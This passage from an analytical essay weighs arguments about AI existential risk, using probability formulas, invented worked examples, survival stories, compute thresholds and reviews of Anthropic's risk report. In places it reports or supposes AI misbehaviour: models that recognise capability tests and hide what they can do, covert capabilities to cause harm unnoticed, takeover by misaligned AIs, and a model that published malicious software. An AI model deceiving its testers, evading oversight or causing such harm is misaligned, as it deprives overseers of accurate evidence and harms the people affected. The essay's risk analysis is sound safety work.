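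All the routes so far could end in one great event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the "decisive" picture and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which AI does many smaller kinds of damage over the years. It might spread false information, enable surveillance and cyberattacks, or put people out of work. Each problem weakens the institutions that would have helped with the next, until a fairly modest shock causes the whole system to collapse permanently. No AI needs to take over or be much more capable than people. Kasirzadeh supports this picture with an analysis of how connected systems fail, but doesn't estimate its probability. This route also has demanding conditions, because the damage has to outpace repair for a long time and the collapse has to be permanent. But the claim that no AI can take over the world doesn't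 rule out either condition.

### Rewriting, long lists and shared causes

One commenter in the forum thread *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* calls the contrast a false dichotomy, because we can write any such claim in either form. For example, "(A and B) or C" is equivalent to "(A or C) and (B or C)". The second version looks conjunctive, but its probability is still 32.5%, and it can still be true through C if A is false.

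In an appendix, Carlsmith restates his argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe. He gives a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the systems. If someone can, he gives a 65% chance that safe versions won't be much harder to build. If they are much harder, he gives an 80% chance that the systems still won't disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. The chance that none of the three happens is 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.2, or about 5% again.

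The commenter is right that we learn very little from calling a model conjunctive or disjunctive. Ten independent routes with a 0.1% chance each give a total risk of only about 1%, while ten necessary conditions with a 99% chance each give about 90%. A missing condition rules out the outcome only if every route requires it, and rewriting the argument doesn't change that.

The length of a list can also distort an estimate. Carlsmith worries that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the overall estimate too much. With a list of alternative routes, the estimate comes out too high, because people also hesitate to give very low probabilities. If someone gives each of ten independent routes a cautious-sounding 5%, the probability of at least one occurring is about 40%. If the right figure for each was 1%, it should have been under 10%.

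Long lists and shared causes both came up in an exchange between Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, and Wei Dai, a fellow forum writer, in the comments on *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo 2020). Ngo had said that the main arguments for danger rely on properties such as agency, so a less agentic AI should be safer, other things being equal. Dai answered that the arguments were "highly disjunctive". He thought most kinds of AGI were probably unsafe whether or not they were very agentic, so it made no sense to call one safer just because it was less agentic.

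Ngo replied that hardly anyone had examined most of the arguments on Dai's list, and that they gained credibility by association with the few that people had studied in detail. He asked how hard Dai tried to imagine each one "conditional on the knowledge that the other arguments are false". He added that the arguments weren't highly disjunctive if they shared premises. Dai said that he had written many of them for the case where the others were false. Ngo withdrew the question, but still thought that people who propose a way for the world to end carry the burden of proof.

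His question is still the right one to ask of any list of routes. The total risk is the chance of the first route, plus the chance that the second happens without the first, plus the chance that the third happens without either. For three independent routes at 10% each, that is 10% + 9% + 8.1% = 27.1%, as before. But if the three always occur together, the second and third add nothing, so the total risk is 10%, and ruling out one route rules out all of them.

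If we rule out the route by discovering that the cause it shares with the other routes is missing, we can rule out those routes too. But if engineers have only blocked the route, the cause may still be there and may lead to harm in another way.

The arithmetic supports Ngo on the narrower question of agency, because removing a route never increases the risk unless it makes another route more likely. But if the remaining routes are as probable as Dai believes, removing one will not reduce the risk by much.

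Shared causes can also improve the outlook. Soares accepts that his conditions for survival are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the rest. If three conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three is 12.5%. If they are always met or missed together, the chance is 50%. Soares stays pessimistic because he thinks humanity has shown little of the competence it would need.

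### Rejecting every way of surviving

People who expect AI to wipe out humanity can also deny the antecedent. They might argue that humanity will survive if scientists hit a barrier that stops AI from becoming extremely powerful, or if governments ban the dangerous research, but that neither will happen. They might then rule out a few more such conditions and conclude that humanity is doomed. Each condition is only sufficient for survival, so ruling them all out proves doom only if the list contains every way of surviving.

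*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) examines four ways humanity might survive. In a "technical plateau", the science of building extremely powerful AI proves too difficult, and in a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. In "alignment", such AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us. In "oversight", people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us. The paper compares the four to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and disaster gets through only where the holes line up.

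They do not commit the fallacy, because they find problems with each story without declaring any of them impossible. They estimate the chance that each of the four stories fails given that the earlier ones have failed, then multiply these chances to get the probability of doom. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the probability of doom is 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, it is one in ten thousand, and if each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. They argue that dismissing the danger requires unreasonable confidence in at least some of these stories.

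In a commentary, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung points out that the calculation assumes the four stories are exhaustive. He describes a scenario that fits none of them well, in which there are many superhuman AIs that people cannot control, and some or all of them have goals that conflict with ours, but each prevents the others from taking over. Dung argues that a defender who added a fifth category for "anything else" would make the list complete only in a logical sense, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

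He concludes that multiplying the probabilities that each survival story fails gives an upper bound on the risk, while arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, and he suggests using them together. This is sensible, but the bounds are only as reliable as the estimates that go into them. The two existing calculations also measure risk over different periods, Carlsmith's up to 2070 and the one by Cappelen and his co-authors over the next few thousand years.

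In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that they have given an upper bound and readily accept rival AIs as a fifth story, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. If you list the obvious reasons why a friend might skip your party, they say, it would be odd if the real reason were something else. This comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is. We know why people skip parties because it happens all the time, but nobody has ever seen a civilisation live alongside machines more powerful than itself.

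The result may not even be an upper bound on the risk. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk to the first story, the technical plateau. If the damage comes from fragile systems that rely on AI everywhere, the collapse could happen even if AI stopped improving. Vredenburgh compares this with a financial crisis, which can happen without any single bank powerful enough to cause it. On this view, a calculation that treats a plateau as a guarantee of survival may underestimate the risk.

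Cappelen and colleagues reply that if fairly weak AIs led to human extinction over hundreds of years, this would not count as a technical plateau, since the systems had proved powerful enough to destroy us. That makes "if there is a technical plateau, humanity survives" true by definition. But then a sceptic can't establish a plateau just by showing that AI has stopped improving. The sceptic would also have to show that existing AI is harmless in the long run.

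## When a missing condition is still evidence of safety

A missing condition can make harm less likely even when the harm could happen without that condition. A household that gives up candles can still have a fire, but a fire is less likely. How much less likely depends on what else in the house could start one.

The same reasoning applies to AI, and a standard formula of probability theory makes it exact. Let A be the condition and C the harm. Write P(C | A) for the probability of C given A. Then:

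P(C) = P(C | A)P(A) + P(C | not-A)P(not-A)

The overall probability of harm is an average of its probability with A and its probability without A, weighted by how likely each situation is. Someone who learns for certain that A is false should drop the first half. What remains is P(C | not-A), the residual probability. Rearranging the formula gives the size of the fall:

P(C) − P(C | not-A) = P(A) × [P(C | A) − P(C | not-A)]

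Learning that A is missing lowers the probability of harm if and only if A was possible to begin with and harm is more likely with A than without it. If A makes no difference, the probability stays the same, and if harm is more likely without A, it rises. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, describes something close to this last case. Today's AI agents are much more capable than they are reliable, and Skorburg thinks this gap protects people from an AI takeover for now. But he also thinks it makes a slower harm more likely, because most ways of making AI reliable involve rebuilding human work around it.

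### A worked example

Suppose A is a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without help, and C is serious harm from a model that may or may not have it. In this invented example, the chance that the model has the capability is 30%, and the chance of serious harm is 40% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The overall risk is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 19%. Ruling out the capability lowers the risk to 10%, about half the original.

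If only the residual probability changes, from 10% to 1%, the overall risk starts at 12.7%, and ruling out the capability lowers it to 1%. The capability is equally dangerous and equally likely to be present in both versions, so someone who knows only that it often leads to harm can't tell which version applies. Even a strict "if A, then C", which sets P(C | A) at 100%, is compatible with any residual probability from 0% to 100%. The necessity premise, "C only if A", would set that probability at 0%.

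People are seldom certain of a necessity premise, though. Someone might be 90% sure that the harm requires the capability, and think that if it doesn't, the harm has a 10% chance of happening without the capability. That leaves a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of the harm when the capability is missing. Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, argue more generally that a valid argument with uncertain premises supports its conclusion only to a degree, and that an invalid argument can still support its conclusion considerably.

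Nor do developers usually learn for certain that a capability is absent. They run a test. Suppose the test detects the capability in 70% of the models that have it and correctly clears 95% of the models that don't. A model can pass in two ways:

- It has the capability and the test misses it: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- It lacks the capability and the test clears it: 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665.

The chance that a model that passes still has the capability is 0.09 / 0.755, or about 12%. Replacing 30% with 12% in the original formula gives a risk of about 13.6%.

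| Invented example | Residual probability 10% | Residual probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before any test | 19% | 12.7% |
| Risk after passing the test | 13.6% | 5.6% |
| Risk if the capability is certainly absent | 10% | 1% |

When the residual probability is 1%, more than four-fifths of the risk remaining after a pass comes from the chance that the test missed something. The closer a capability comes to being necessary for the harm, the more the test's quality matters.

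The calculation assumes that the test result is related to harm only through the capability. That assumption can fail if a model recognises the test and hides what it can do, because a model that deceives its testers may also be more dangerous than average. If models that have the capability but pass the test cause serious harm 70% of the time instead of 40%, a pass lowers the 19% risk only to about 17%.

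### Does "if A, then C" supply any of this?

Some philosophers have used probability to defend denying the antecedent. Godden and Zenker report that Stone argued in 2012 that the inference can be good because people ought to reason from their total evidence. If A counts in favour of C, then not-A should count against C, sometimes strongly enough to justify concluding that C is false.

Stone is right about the direction, because P(C) is an average of the probability of C with A and the probability of C without A. If one is above the average, the other must be below it. Godden and Zenker reply that the strength of the inference depends on facts that aren't in the "if" sentence. They picture all possibilities as a line of length 1, with one stretch where A is true and another where C is true. "If A, then C", read strictly, means that the A stretch lies inside the C stretch, but it doesn't determine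 how much of the C stretch lies outside A.

Suppose A takes up 0.30 of the line. If C takes up 0.31, hardly any of C lies outside A, and the residual probability is 0.01 / 0.70, or about 1.4%. If C takes up 0.80, the residual probability is 0.50 / 0.70, or about 71%. The "if" sentence is true in both cases, so a person needs background knowledge to tell which case applies. Godden and Zenker think an arguer who relies on such knowledge should state it.

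This seems to be the better standard for public arguments about AI. Stone's point allows a writer to offer the absence of self-improvement or an independent power supply as evidence of safety. But readers can't judge how strong that evidence is until the writer also says how likely the harm would be without the condition.

How far the estimated risk falls also depends on where a person started, and on whether they accept that A is false or merely stop claiming that it is true. *Denying The Antecedent Probabilized* (2014) separates these two responses. In the invented example, someone sure that the model had the capability would put the risk at 40%. They would return to 19% if they withdrew that claim, and go down to 10% if they accepted that the model lacks the capability.

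In the paper's main case, the critic wins by showing that C is "probably" false, meaning less than 50% likely. That is a weak standard for catastrophes. Serious harm with a 10% chance of happening probably won't happen, but few people would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing.

### When the missing thing is an argument

A flaw in an argument for danger doesn't prove safety, but it can still be a reason to worry less. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that failing to find a good argument for a claim lowers the claim's probability under four conditions. In plain terms:

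- We are unsure how many good arguments for the claim exist.
- The more there are, the more likely the claim is to be true.
- The more there are, the less likely we are to have found none.
- Once we know how many there are, our failure to find one tells us nothing further about the claim.

The proof requires the second and third conditions to hold strictly for at least one pair of numbers we consider possible, such as zero good arguments and one.

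Failing to find a good argument for an AI catastrophe is stronger evidence of safety when the search was more likely to find one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that such an argument exists, and that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 20%. If capable people do a search that would have an 80% chance of finding an existing argument, and they find nothing, the risk falls to about 13%. If the search would have only a 10% chance, the risk falls to about 19.5%. Spending an afternoon reading weak arguments for catastrophe on social media is closer to the second search.

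Eva and Hartmann acknowledge that the same method works in reverse. Someone who has found no good argument for or against a claim can't count only the lack of arguments for it, a mistake they call "selective epistemic vision". They allow an exception when only arguments in favour are relevant. In an example they take from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, nobody has a separate proof that green goblins don't exist, but the lack of any reason to believe in them is enough to conclude that they don't.

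AI safety is a poor fit for the goblin exception because a developer can gather positive evidence that a system is safe, though this evidence is currently thin. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months, since nobody knows whether recursive self-improvement will suddenly produce systems that can overpower humanity. A sceptic who treats the lack of a good argument for catastrophe as evidence of safety also has to take into account the lack of strong positive evidence that these systems are safe.

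### How much to concede to a critique of instrumental convergence

Many arguments that AI might take over rely on instrumental convergence. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* defines this roughly as the claim that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for achieving their goals, and will therefore pursue it. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this claim to argue that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligence.

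In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a forum post from late October, Arepo (2026) argues against the instrumental convergence thesis. Arepo claims no expertise beyond two or three hundred hours of recent study and some earlier reading. Arepo groups the thesis with other sweeping predictions that people made before there was any data, few of which, Arepo says, have come true. Arepo also argues that the thesis has been defined so vaguely that it may not have predicted anything, and that on the best reading Arepo can find, it is a poor general model of how AI behaves.

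The post's longer title on the Effective Altruism Forum includes the words "so pls slightly lower", so Arepo is asking for a modest adjustment. To conclude instead that AI will not take over would deny the antecedent. Arepo's stronger practical complaint is that scenarios based on the thesis get too much attention and may do harm by encouraging warlike and nationalistic feeling.

Whether "slightly" is right depends on how likely the reader thinks takeover is if the thesis is false. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reader gives the thesis a 60% chance of being true, and takeover a 20% chance if the thesis is true and 10% if it is false. The reader's overall estimate of takeover is 16%. If Arepo persuades this reader to lower the chance of the thesis to 40%, the estimate falls slightly, to 14%. A second reader, who differs only in giving takeover a 0.5% chance if the thesis is false,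 should go from 12.2% to 8.3%, a drop of about a third. "Slightly" therefore suits people who have other reasons to expect takeover. For example, somebody might deliberately build a system to gain power, and that risk doesn't depend on any thesis about what most goals favour.

Calling the thesis incoherent is also different from calling it false. If it is too vague to be true or false, rejecting it doesn't establish that most goals *don't* favour power. Readers lose one reason for expecting takeover and must rely on the rest of their evidence. Arepo's claim that the thesis describes actual AI behaviour badly could do more than remove that reason, because it is evidence about the systems themselves. Arepo opens with Gallow's line that the dangers of AI "are not easily identified from the armchair", and AI's safety isn't easily identified that way either.

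### Limited capabilities as a reason for low risk

Developers and their reviewers already rely on missing conditions when they judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers don't want) on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others concern how likely misalignment is and whether safeguards would catch it.

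In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), gave their best guess in October that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions.

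Their inference from limited capability to low risk is reasonable because the capability is nearly necessary for the harm. A model can't cause a catastrophe on its own initiative unless it can carry out a catastrophic act before people stop it. Without that ability, its aims make little difference, so reviewers can be unsure about alignment and still call the risk low. The residual probability is small, as in the right-hand column of the table.

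The same evidence offers much less reassurance about lesser harms, since Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository without being capable of catastrophe. It also offers little reassurance about misuse, because people who misuse a model supply some of the missing abilities themselves.

When the residual probability is small, the reviewers' conclusion depends heavily on whether the capability really is missing. Anthropic lists as limitations of its own case that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often. Either would make a clean result weaker evidence than it looks.

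The conclusion also holds only for a limited time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had reached a similar judgement a year earlier, partly because Claude Opus 4 could do relatively little. Anthropic had extended its argument about Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models, but only within a specified scope. Limiting the scope is good practice, because one model's inability to do something is no evidence about a later model that can.

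Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving and also getting harder to measure. The two trends make each other worse. The invented example with the 10% residual probability can be extended to a next model that has a 60% chance of having the capability, with a test that now detects it only 40% of the time. If that model passes, the chance that it has the capability is about 49%, and the risk is about 24.6%. That is higher than the earlier model's 19% risk before testing, even though the developer could truthfully report that both models had passed the same test.

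Change may not be gradual, either. Anthropic also warns that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

Once a model has the capability, the risk is P(C | A) rather than the residual probability. P(C | A) depends on whether the model is aligned and whether the safeguards work, and Jurkovic and colleagues found Anthropic's evidence weakest on these points. A developer that has relied on limited capabilities therefore needs to have gathered evidence about alignment and safeguards before its model gains the capability.

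### Training-compute thresholds

Regulators often treat the computing power used to train a model as a rough sign of what it can do, because they can apply this measure before anyone has tested the model. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act then classes the model as having systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack.

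The Act does not presume that a model is safe because it used fewer than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can place such a model in the same class as those above the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users. A developer can also contest the presumption for a model above the line by arguing that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Crossing the line is therefore neither necessary nor strictly sufficient for the classification. In practice, though, a model below the line avoids the heavier duties until someone notices its capabilities.

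California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold and below the Californian one, though its capabilities are the same in both places.

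Either line becomes weaker evidence as training methods improve. In the formula, let A now be a training run above the line and C a dangerous capability. Better algorithms raise the residual probability because developers can reach the same capability with less computing power. Suppose that training methods become three times as efficient every year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, well under the European line. A small training run would still be some evidence of limited ability, but less each year. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when algorithmic improvements make it necessary.
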